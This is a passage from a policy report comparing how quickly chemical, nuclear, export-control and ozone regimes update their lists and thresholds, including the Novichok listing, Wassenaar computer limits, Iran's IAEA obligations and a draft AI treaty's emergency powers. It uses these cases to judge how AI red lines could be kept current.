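The new entries bound all parties on the same day, but states still had to put them into practice. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) told governments to review their laws and change them through their own constitutional processes. A state already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared site and planning to continue in 2021 had to declare the site by 2 October 2020, 943 days after the attack. The first reports on past activities were due in March 2021.

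The United States, one of the three sponsors, had not updated its own regulations when the new entries took effect. The rule that brought them into American law was due for publication seven months later, on 7 January 2021, according to the official text reposted in Visual Compliance's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations*.

Canada's case is more confusing. Global Affairs Canada's *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020) reports that Canada, another of the sponsors, announced in March 2020 that it was putting Novichoks under control through its implementing law. Yet Canada's official treaty series gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes entered into force for Canada, 243 days after the date for everyone else. It is hard to see how both entry-into-force dates can be right, because Article XV sets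 a single date for all parties and makes no exception for one that needs longer.

Even the uncontroversial saxitoxin change took years to reach some national laws. Finland timed its new legislation to take effect on the same day as the change, 31 October 1999, and was the first to notify the OPCW. Other states were still amending their laws the following January, according to OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). An official explanatory note on the site umwelt-online shows that Germany was only adopting the change in 2003. For more than three years, German rules had required 30 days' notice for shipments that no longer needed advance notice under the Convention.

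Part of the problem is that countries copy the schedules into their own laws, and each copy must be updated separately. Canada's implementing act reprints the annex. In June 2024, the government's website still listed the act as last amended in June 2019, five months before the conference added the Novichoks to the schedules. A bill in Canada's Parliament, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, proposed deleting the copy so that Canadian law would always match the treaty's current list.

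## Control lists that are revised every year and decisions taken between meetings

Many of the governments that took 600 days to list the Novichoks also keep control lists outside any treaty. They do this through supplier groups, in which exporting countries informally agree on goods that each will sell abroad only under licence. The four main groups are the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods; the Missile Technology Control Regime; the Nuclear Suppliers Group; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses).

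Brockmann explains in *The multilateral export control regimes* that all four groups decide by consensus and that their decisions bind members politically, not legally. Each member then writes the agreed controls into its own law. These groups have no treaty text to amend, so they should find it easier than a treaty body to keep a definition current.

### A year in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Thirty-three countries, including Russia, founded it in 1996, and India became the 42nd member in 2017. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes how the members change their lists.

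A proposal can begin with a licensing officer who sees companies misreading an entry, a defence ministry that notices a gap, or a company whose foreign rivals sell the same product freely. Only a government can submit the proposal. The form has thirteen sections, including the old and new wording, the technical justification, whether countries outside the Arrangement sell the item, and a date for reviewing the change. Governments submit about 60 proposals a year on average, usually in early March.

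An Expert Group then works through the proposals in two formal sessions of about two weeks each, with informal talks over the summer. The experts settle some quickly and form working groups for others. After the first session they take a poll of each state's position. Proposals that win agreement go to the Plenary, a two-day meeting in early December that takes all the formal decisions. The others fail or return the next year, and by an unwritten rule a proposal can stay under consideration for only three years.

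Some countries use the Wassenaar lists directly, so changes apply there immediately. Others need almost a year to translate the text or fit it into a list with a different structure. Expertise France, a French public agency, notes that European governments have to wait for translations into 24 languages.

Evans estimates that a change to Wassenaar's control lists takes at least a year from proposal to application, and often much longer. That is no faster than an unopposed change to the annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Wassenaar's members consider some 60 proposals every year, while the Convention's parties completed three changes in 23 years. The fixed calendar probably helps, because nobody has to decide that a problem is serious enough to start a special procedure. Most of the delay in the Novichok listing occurred at that step.

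### The limit on computer performance

For decades Western governments required a licence to export powerful computers, so they had to define which computers counted. CoCom's 1954 list covered "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines". As civilian uses spread, CoCom tried to single out the most powerful machines, but manufacturers kept bringing out designs that its definitions did not fit. It finally settled on a formula called composite theoretical performance, which rates a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials had invented the measure for export controls and no company used it for anything else, so manufacturers had to take new measurements to find out whether they needed a licence.

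Wassenaar inherited the formula, and the United States also set its own limits for about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The table shows both limits in MTOPS. The American figures come mainly from two reports by the audit office of the US Congress, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

| Date | American limit | Wassenaar limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military users) | – |
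| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6,500 |
| December 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 28,000 |
| December 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Wassenaar kept falling behind the United States, its most important member. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) records that President Clinton raised the American limit to 85,000 six weeks after Wassenaar had caught up with the limit of August 2000. The United States wrote Wassenaar's figure of 28,000 into its own regulations only in March 2002, according to the Federal Register (2002). By then it had announced a limit of 190,000, almost seven times as high, without first getting the other members' agreement. American exporters gained an advantage over competitors who still had to observe the old limit, and State Department officials told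 GAO that acting alone might make consensus harder to reach on other questions. The other members accepted 190,000 eleven months after the announcement.

The American limit did not keep a steady pace with the technology either. It did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, and then the government revised it five times in two and a half years. For civilian buyers, it rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, doubling every 15 months. According to Evans, computer performance was likely to double in about two years, though nobody was sure. The limit rose much faster than that estimate implies.

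Part of the reason is that the government began basing the limit on a larger kind of machine. In August 2000 it expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit just above them. It based the January 2002 limit on servers with 32 processors, and announced it about five months after an industry coalition had asked for a change. Industry representatives had told officials that such servers would soon be sold in large numbers, and the President's report to Congress named ten companies as producers. When GAO contacted the companies that May, only one was making them.

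A worse problem was that the limit no longer had much to do with danger. Defence officials said they had based the limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs. In 2001 another American agency had concluded that a computer of 10,000 MTOPS would already be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers, and the sale of faster computers did not change that.

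The government could reasonably argue that buyers could get around any limit on single machines. By May 1999 engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the United States set the following year. GAO itself concluded in 2000 that clusters made the controls ineffective, but two years later it criticised the higher limit partly because clusters were hard to operate. Both points can be true, although the first weakens the case for the controls and the second supports it. The old limit was also not stopping many sales. In 2001 exporters applied for 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one.

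Replacing the MTOPS measure took longer than raising the control threshold. In December 1997 a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two. The rating depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory. In 2002 the US Commerce Department said it could not replace MTOPS without a change in the law. Wassenaar agreed on a new formula in December 2005, eight years after the group met, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

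The new formula counts trillions of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second and weights them by processor type. The United States set its limit at 0.75 of these units. All but one of the 29 computers it had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 fell below the new limit, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Wassenaar raised the limit again in December 2009. Fourteen months later, in February 2011, the President sent Congress the report that US law required for such a change, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

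Wassenaar's performance threshold for computers is the closest precedent for a numerical AI threshold, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. Evans puts the usual time from a Wassenaar proposal to national law at around two years, or about one doubling of computer performance. In two years, METR's time horizon would double between three and seven times. Negotiators could set a threshold in advance for where they expect the technology to be, as Wassenaar's experts tried to do. But they would have to choose between 11-fold and 100-fold growth, and a wrong guess would matter far more than it did for computers.

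A limit on training computation that is meant to track danger might also have to fall over time, because developers need less and less computation to reach the same ability. Few companies would ask their government for a lower limit, whereas computer exporters lobbied to raise the limit on computer exports.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar added a kind of surveillance software to its control list after little public debate. During the Arab Spring, activists had learned that repressive governments were using Western surveillance tools to spy on them, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Britain and France wanted to control exports of these tools. The targets were companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

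The new text defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to extract data or make a program run someone else's instructions. Wassenaar listed the systems for commanding and delivering intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

But people who defend computers use the same techniques. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code to show that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the code to the company that made the program. If that company is in another country, this could count as exporting controlled technology under the new wording. Just Security warned that governments would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher but left out self-updating programs and information about software flaws. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be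 hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) adds that the text could have hindered experts who share the control tools of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to shut them down.

The United States published draft rules in May 2015 and received many objections from companies and civil society, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. It then took the question back to Wassenaar, and BSA (2017), a software industry association, was still asking for more progress in April 2017. That December, Wassenaar's members exempted disclosing software flaws and responding to cyber attacks. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had helped renegotiate the text, wrote in The Hill that the result was substantial and important progress.

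The 2013 listing had some of its intended effect. According to another article in Just Security, VUPEN, a French company that sold ways of exploiting unknown flaws, announced that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. But the members needed four years to repair the definition. In the meantime, governments could apply a text that covered too much or, like the United States, hold off and control nothing. Consulting researchers for a year before the listing would probably have done less harm than this delay.

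The red line in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* against AI that finds and exploits software flaws would face the same difficulty, because defenders also want AI to find flaws. The campaign's wording partly addresses this by comparing how fast the AI works with how fast people patch the flaws. Negotiators would still have to define when testing an exploit counts as an attack.

### Deciding by silence

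The Australia Group uses a silence procedure to decide some questions that cannot wait for an annual meeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) explains that members provisionally accept a measure at a meeting, and the measure counts as adopted unless one of them objects by a fixed date. This gives delegates time to consult their governments without arranging another meeting.

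The Australia Group made one such decision between two of its annual plenaries. At a meeting in Bratislava on 5 and 6 February 2020, its members provisionally agreed to control 24 precursors of Novichok agents, with a deadline of 28 February. The group announced the listing on that date, 22 days after the meeting (Australia Group, 2020). At the fast pace, METR's time horizon would grow by about 15% in 22 days.

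But those 22 days cover only the last step. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had added the agents themselves to its schedules three months earlier. Evans notes that the Australia Group generally lets the parties act first, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the Bratislava talks as a continuation of earlier discussions. The group took almost two years to act after the Salisbury attack. The United States applied the new controls on 17 June 2020, ten days after the slower treaty procedure had brought the agents under the Convention's strictest rules.

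The same Bratislava meeting also considered the group's existing control on devices that hold the chambers in which laboratories grow microorganisms. Manufacturers had begun to sell disposable chambers with rigid walls that needed no separate holder, and these had gained a significant share of the market. The members clarified in a note that the existing entry covered these chambers, so they did not have to write a new one. They did this before the old wording became useless.

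National law is usually the slowest part. The next table compares the dates of several Wassenaar and Australia Group decisions with the dates the United States applied them. The US dates come from official notices, including three from the Bureau of Industry and Security: *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), a 2011 notice, and *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015).

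| Decision | Group's decision | Applied in the United States | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer limit of 28,000 MTOPS | December 2000 | March 2002 | 15 months |
| Computer limit of 190,000 MTOPS | December 2002 | December 2003 | 12 months |
| New formula for computers | December 2005 | April 2006 | Over 4 months |
| Australia Group decision by silence | November 2010 | September 2011 | 10 months |
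| Australia Group decision by silence | After a meeting in November 2013 | June 2015 | Up to 19 months |
| Novichok precursors | February 2020 | June 2020 | Almost 4 months |

Even the shortest of these delays lasts about as long as one doubling of METR's time horizon at the fast pace. The variation suggests that officials can move quickly when a subject has their attention and otherwise let decisions pile up. In December 2024, according to the Federal Register, the United States applied the results of four Australia Group meetings, some from 2023, in a single rule.

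A body that meets between its main conferences may lack the power to make decisions at those meetings. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years. Since 2003 they have also met in between, but for most of that time their mandate was only to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action". If a new technique raised doubts, a year after a review conference, about what the treaty covered, the parties could discuss the question at once but had to wait about four years to settle it.

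### Interpreting a treaty from outside

Supplier groups have no treaty of their own, but one of them interprets the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. Under that treaty, a party may send a country without nuclear weapons equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing nuclear material only if the material is subject to international safeguards. The treaty does not define which equipment the phrase covers, and exporters interpret it differently.

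In 1971 a group of 15 states began to meet informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They had agreed on a list by 1974, which is not especially quick given that all 15 governments wanted one. The group, which became known as the Zangger Committee, can clarify an entry by consensus without changing the treaty's text, for example by spelling out which components the entry covers.

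The committee can interpret the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared", but it cannot list equipment that falls outside it. This excludes dual-use equipment, such as a machine tool that could make parts for a weapon or a car, because it is not especially designed or prepared for nuclear work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can list such equipment because it is not bound by the treaty's wording.

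Informal control lists can also go decades with little change. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group began a full review in 2010, its list of specialised nuclear equipment had hardly changed since the 1970s, nor its dual-use list since the 1990s. The members considered about 120 proposals over three years and approved 54. They could have made many of these changes much earlier, but they had no annual deadline for reviewing the lists.

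The groups also have a safeguard for goods their lists miss. Between 2002 and 2004, the Australia Group, the missile group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group each adopted a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments control an unlisted item if it may be meant for a weapons programme. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rule on toxic chemicals, this makes gaps in a list less serious, but officials need to know what the buyer intends in order to apply it.

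### When one member objects

Any Wassenaar member can block the annual changes to its control lists. Evans mentions that several states had already vetoed all of a year's changes to make a political point. The problem became much bigger after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The members still agree on some changes, but Western governments have found it hard to add important new technologies.

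In 2023 and 2024 some Wassenaar members, including Britain, France, Spain, Canada and the United States, stopped waiting for the whole group to agree and adopted largely matching national controls on technologies such as quantum computers. The American rules, published in September 2024, let exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that advises exporters, reports that specialists call this approach "Wassenaar Minus One".

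Coordinating this way removes the veto, but it also removes the meeting where everyone agrees on the wording. Each government can later change or reinterpret its own text, and companies in countries that do not join can make the sales instead. The dispute over the American computer limit was an early example of both problems. The other members eventually followed then, but Russia is unlikely to do so this time.

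Russia's objection delayed the Chemical Weapons Convention's own listing of the Novichok precursors, but it could not delay the Australia Group's, because Russia is not a member. Much of the speed of supplier groups therefore comes from the absence of states that might object. That is reasonable for export controls, which are meant to keep goods from certain buyers. But some countries outside the Australia Group have publicly questioned why its members restrict trade in chemicals that the Convention does not list. In a count by Kelle that Evans quotes, 24 of the 63 precursors on the group's list were on none of the Convention's schedules.

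An AI red line would have to bind the countries that build the most advanced systems. China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the Australia Group. A group without China could probably update a list of restricted chips or software every year, but it could not bind Chinese developers. If China joined, it would have the same veto as every other member.

The members are not firmly bound either. Russia and Ukraine treated Wassenaar's dual-use list as a reference list instead of a control list, according to Evans, and the United States has reinterpreted the missile group's rules on drones on its own. Export controls also apply mainly when something leaves a country, so they generally would not cover a company that trains a prohibited AI system at home and runs it there.

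## Technical bodies, emergency orders and provisional application

States can agree in advance to be bound by a rule before each government has approved it. They can give a common body the power to decide, let an official issue orders that lapse unless governments confirm them, or apply a treaty provisionally while parliaments consider it. The first two can speed up the decision and make ratification unnecessary, while provisional application only shortens the wait after negotiators have agreed.

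### Advice and decisions

Most technical bodies in arms control only advise. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of 25 independent experts who report to the Director-General, could study the Novichok agents but could not propose or adopt a new entry in the schedules. Similarly, the 40-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 assesses evidence but cannot make or change rules. Good advice can settle factual disputes sooner, but it doesn't remove a state's power to block a change.

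Some bodies can make decisions that bind even the states that voted against them. Governments seldom agree to this, and usually only for a narrow subject. One of the clearest precedents is in environmental law.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much each country may make and use of the chemicals listed in its annexes. The parties can tighten or relax the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which needs no ratification.

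A proposed adjustment must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that considers it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided that this includes a majority of the voting developing countries with special terms under the Protocol and a majority of the other voting parties. An adopted adjustment binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the UN sends formal notice.

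The table shows how long four rounds of adjustments took. The dates come from the official text of the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and two official United Nations notices, both titled *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996 and 2018).

| Meeting | Decision | Entry into force | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
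| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 301 |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 |
| Quito | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 224 |

The delays are longer than six months because the six-month period starts only when the UN issues its notice, which it did six weeks after the Quito meeting and two months after the Vienna meeting. In seven to ten months, METR's time horizon would grow four- to sevenfold at the fast pace and two- to threefold at the slow one. Counting the six months before the meeting, an adjustment takes at least 13 months from proposal to legal effect.

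The parties can adjust limits only for chemicals already on the lists. At Quito, for example, they adjusted the limits on HCFCs, a group of older refrigerants. From 2020, richer countries could make and use small amounts of these only to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The adjustment also allowed them for servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines, and treating burns with medical sprays.

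To add a new substance, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought the refrigerants known as HFCs under the Protocol. It entered into force more than 26 months later, on 1 January 2019, according to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The amendment had the 20 ratifications it needed by 17 November 2017, according to a notice from the United Nations (2017), but the negotiators had set the beginning of 2019 as the earliest date for entry into force.

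Under the Protocol, expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, but the parties make the decisions. On a narrow set of questions, each party has given up its right to refuse what a large majority of the others want. This was easier to accept because companies were developing substitutes and poorer countries had longer deadlines and financial help.

An AI agreement could copy this procedure for numerical limits, since a limit on training computation is much like a limit on tonnes of refrigerant. But a new kind of AI system that the definitions did not cover would be more like a new substance, and adding it would probably require an amendment.

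### The IAEA's rule on new nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections under "safeguards" agreements with the agency. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

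Iran's agreement requires it to send the IAEA the design of a new nuclear plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". A lower-ranking document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the exact deadline in a clause called Code 3.1. The standard deadline was originally 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a country could spend years building a plant before telling anyone. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme. The next year, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors decided that states should report a plant as soon as they choose to build it.

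The Board acted within about a year, but each state had to accept the new rule before it could be added to that state's existing arrangements, and Iran took eleven years to do so. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) gives the date of acceptance as 26 February 2003, four days after the agency's Director General finished a visit during which Iran first declared two enrichment plants at Natanz. The smaller plant was nearly complete, and Iran planned to install more than 50,000 centrifuges in the larger one.

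The same report lists five ways in which Iran had failed to meet its obligations, including undeclared uranium imports. Building Natanz in secret is not among them, presumably because the old rule allowed it. The rule's outdated deadline had let Iran leave its most important facility unreported until it was nearly ready.

Iran told the IAEA in March 2007 that it was going back to the 180-day rule. The agency's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran could not do this on its own, because changing the arrangements required both sides to agree. But the adviser found it hard to call the step a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement's wording was broad and the agency had accepted the old deadline as compatible with it for 22 years. Seventeen years after the Board's decision, more than 60 states with little or no nuclear material, and 27 others without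 a full safeguards agreement in force, were still not bound by a similar rule.

The lawyer was firmer about Iran's refusal to let inspectors into a reactor under construction at Arak. The safeguards agreement itself gave the agency the right to check designs, so the refusal was also inconsistent with that agreement. A rule in a subsidiary document is easier to update, but a state that stops following it can more plausibly argue that it has broken nothing important.

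The argument has continued since. In June 2024 the Board again called the early-notice rule "a legal obligation for Iran" (IAEA, 2025). That same month, Iran's official position, published by the state news agency IRNA (2024), was that the rule was one of a set of voluntary measures that Iran had ended in February 2021. The European Union replies that no state can suspend the rule unilaterally. In September 2026, 34 years after the Board's decision, Iran was still not applying the rule while it continued to develop new facilities, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in Iran* (2026).

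### A 30-day emergency power for AI

The most detailed design for AI goes further than either precedent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. They acknowledge there is no political will for such a treaty yet.

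The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP). Smaller runs would need approval only if they used more than 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would coordinate monitoring, keep a list of permitted training methods and propose changes to technical definitions.

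If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General could, without waiting for the Council, change the computation thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would take effect immediately and lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

On paper, the change would take legal effect as soon as it was proposed. But the two governments would have only 30 days to agree on keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union needed almost four years to agree on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant. Confirming a number should be easier than writing a definition, though perhaps not if one side would have to stop its largest project as a result.

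After 30 days, either government can end an emergency change by withholding its approval. It might be able to act sooner, because another clause gives each Executive Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. According to the commentary, rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". Scher and colleagues do not specify whether a government could use this veto on the first day, or whether the Director-General could issue the same order again after it lapsed.

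Each government also has a less obvious veto, over who becomes Director-General. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and all its active decisions require consensus. If the two governments could not agree on a successor, there might be nobody to issue an emergency order.

The draft is unclear about what the Council has to do for ordinary changes. Some passages suggest that the technical body's changes stand unless a member vetoes them, while others describe them as proposals. A government would have to object openly to stop a change that stands by default, but it could stop one that needs approval by doing nothing.

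The consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength, but it also makes them harder to tighten. If algorithms improve and a threshold needs to come down, a government that benefits from the old threshold only has to wait 30 days.

The draft's rules for approving and pausing runs may matter more than its emergency power. A run between the two thresholds could not start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if it saw worrying behaviour. These pauses have no 30-day limit, although the general veto presumably applies to them. Inspectors could therefore stop a dangerous run even if the upper threshold were too high. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general rule on toxic chemicals similarly covers agents that nobody has listed.

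The emergency power would be most useful for training below the approval threshold. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips running at half capacity could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. If someone published a much more efficient training method, people could use it on small, unmonitored machines within about a week. The Director-General could lower the approval threshold the same day.

Changing the size at which clusters are monitored would be slower in practice. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit of 16 chips might have to fall to 8. States would get 120 days at the start of the agreement to find their clusters and move them into declared facilities. If owners of newly covered clusters needed close to that long, an emergency order would lapse well before they complied.

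The chips might eventually shorten this last step. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that could verify or enforce rules about their use. An international body would decide which chips need such controls. The report also discusses rule updates that expire after a limited time, and ways to extend an update when the states that must approve it disagree. A change in the rules might then reach data centres about as quickly as a software update. But Aarne and Petrie say existing commercial security designs are probably not good enough, and rivals would have to trust a new design, the factories that make it and whoever sends the updates.

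### Thresholds in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a delegated power over an AI threshold. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is ten times the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Developers may legally exceed the EU threshold, but they then have extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

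The European Commission, the Union's executive, can change this threshold through a "delegated act", without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law across the Union. The Council can object only by a qualified majority, so no single government has a veto. Even six months is shorter than the quickest Montreal Protocol adjustment in the table, although the Commission also needs time to prepare its proposal.

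The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is harmless. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage than it would in a treaty that relied on the threshold alone.

The Act's list of banned practices, which includes social scoring, is much harder to change. The Commission must review each year whether the list needs amending, but only Parliament and the Council can amend it, through ordinary legislation. The Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force, though a single new ban could be faster. The Union delegated the power to change a numerical threshold but kept decisions about prohibitions for its legislators, much as the Montreal parties require an amendment to add new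 substances. AI red lines are prohibitions, so the European precedent supports delegating the power to adjust thresholds within a red line more than the power to draw a new one.

It is also hard to copy outside Europe. EU member states have accepted majority votes on common laws for decades, and the Union's courts can enforce those laws. The United States and China have no such arrangement with each other or with anyone else.

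### Provisional application

Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it separately. Provisional application ends for a state once it notifies the others that it does not intend to join, unless they have agreed otherwise. The Convention sets no notice period for this.

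The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty could take effect, and the parties later agreed to apply it provisionally from 17 July 1992. This was 115 days before it entered into force on 9 November, almost two years after it was signed. Provisional application could not have begun much earlier, because the new states first had to divide the Soviet allowance among themselves.

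Syria's case was faster. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 and an American threat to respond with force, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The Convention would not bind it for another 30 days, so Syria declared that it would apply the treaty provisionally at once. Inspectors arrived on 1 October and the destruction of equipment began five days later, before the treaty was in force for Syria. The early start did not ensure honesty, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017.

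In both cases the treaty entered into force within months. Iran has applied its Additional Protocol provisionally for much longer without ever ratifying it. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. Iran signed it in December 2003 and, as a UK government paper confirms, stopped applying it in February 2006, the month the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

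Iran resumed provisional application in January 2016 under the nuclear deal it had reached with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in late 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop the voluntary measures, which ended in February 2021. The IAEA reached a technical understanding with Iran that gave the parties to the deal three months to find a solution, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA secures 'temporary understanding' with Iran*. Iran and the agency agreed on a later arrangement in Cairo in 2025, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November 2025, according to the IAEA (2026).

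This gave inspectors more than seven years of wider access they would not otherwise have had. But the access ended both times during a crisis, when it mattered most. A ratified protocol would have been harder to leave, though Iran's conduct over the early-notice rule suggests ratification might not have changed much.

Constitutions limit provisional application too. Many require a parliament's consent before a treaty can bind the state, and provisional application begins before that consent. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, for example, applied provisionally only where this was consistent with a signatory's constitution and laws. Russia signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague held that the treaty had nevertheless bound Russia, and ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. A Dutch court read the constitutional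 condition differently and set the award aside in 2016, but a higher court restored the award in 2020.

Domestic law would probably matter more for an AI treaty than it did for tanks. The governments that applied the conventional forces treaty owned the tanks and could order their armies to comply. Most frontier AI systems belong to companies. An American president could announce that the United States would apply an AI treaty provisionally, but would need existing legal powers or a new law from Congress to stop a company from training a model.

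States can also apply a treaty change provisionally. The Kigali Amendment lets any party declare that it will observe the new limits before ratifying them. A group of willing states could likewise apply a new AI definition from the day they adopt it, but this would not shorten the negotiations before adoption. The talks on autonomous weapons took twelve years to reach an agreed description, and they would have taken just as long if every government had promised to apply the result immediately.

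### Objections to delegation

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could rewrite terms that also bind the other parties. An amendment would take effect when the Executive Council agreed on it. The other parties could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. The draft allows the Council to grow but keeps it small so that fewer governments have to agree on a change. This may suit the United States and China, but other governments would have good reason to reject it.

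The Montreal Protocol is less open to this objection. Its parties know in advance which numbers a majority can change, and it requires separate majorities so that neither the richer nor the poorer countries can outvote the other group. An AI treaty could require the consent of the United States and China plus a majority of the other parties. Changes would take longer than under the draft, but without giving every member a veto.

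Giving the decision to experts does not remove the problem of consent either. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a council of experts that would decide when it is safe to relax limits on AI. Governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most or how cautious to be, and would then see its judgment as a limit on their sovereignty. Finke expects this to make them less likely to join.

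One reply is to let unhappy states leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large AI data centre so far, so that parties could react if an outsider started to catch up. States would accept delegation more readily if they could leave at short notice, but they could also escape the limits more easily, as Iran's two exits from provisional application show. The longer period seems better for a technology that could be dangerous even if only one country develops it, provided that states would still sign.

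Secrecy creates a different problem, because the technical body would base an emergency order on intelligence, confidential code or unpublished tests. Under the draft, it would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, while the other parties might get only summaries and have to accept a stricter limit without seeing the evidence. A detailed explanation could also do harm, because an order that restricts a particular training method reveals that the method works. Governments kept the Novichoks out of the original chemical schedules for much the same reason.

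The draft offers a partial remedy by allowing the Council to invite selected parties to closed sessions and show them sensitive material. Another would be to publish regular reports, as the IAEA does on national programmes even though it must protect confidential information. Neither would fully satisfy a government that distrusts the body, but most governments already accept some IAEA findings that they cannot check for themselves.

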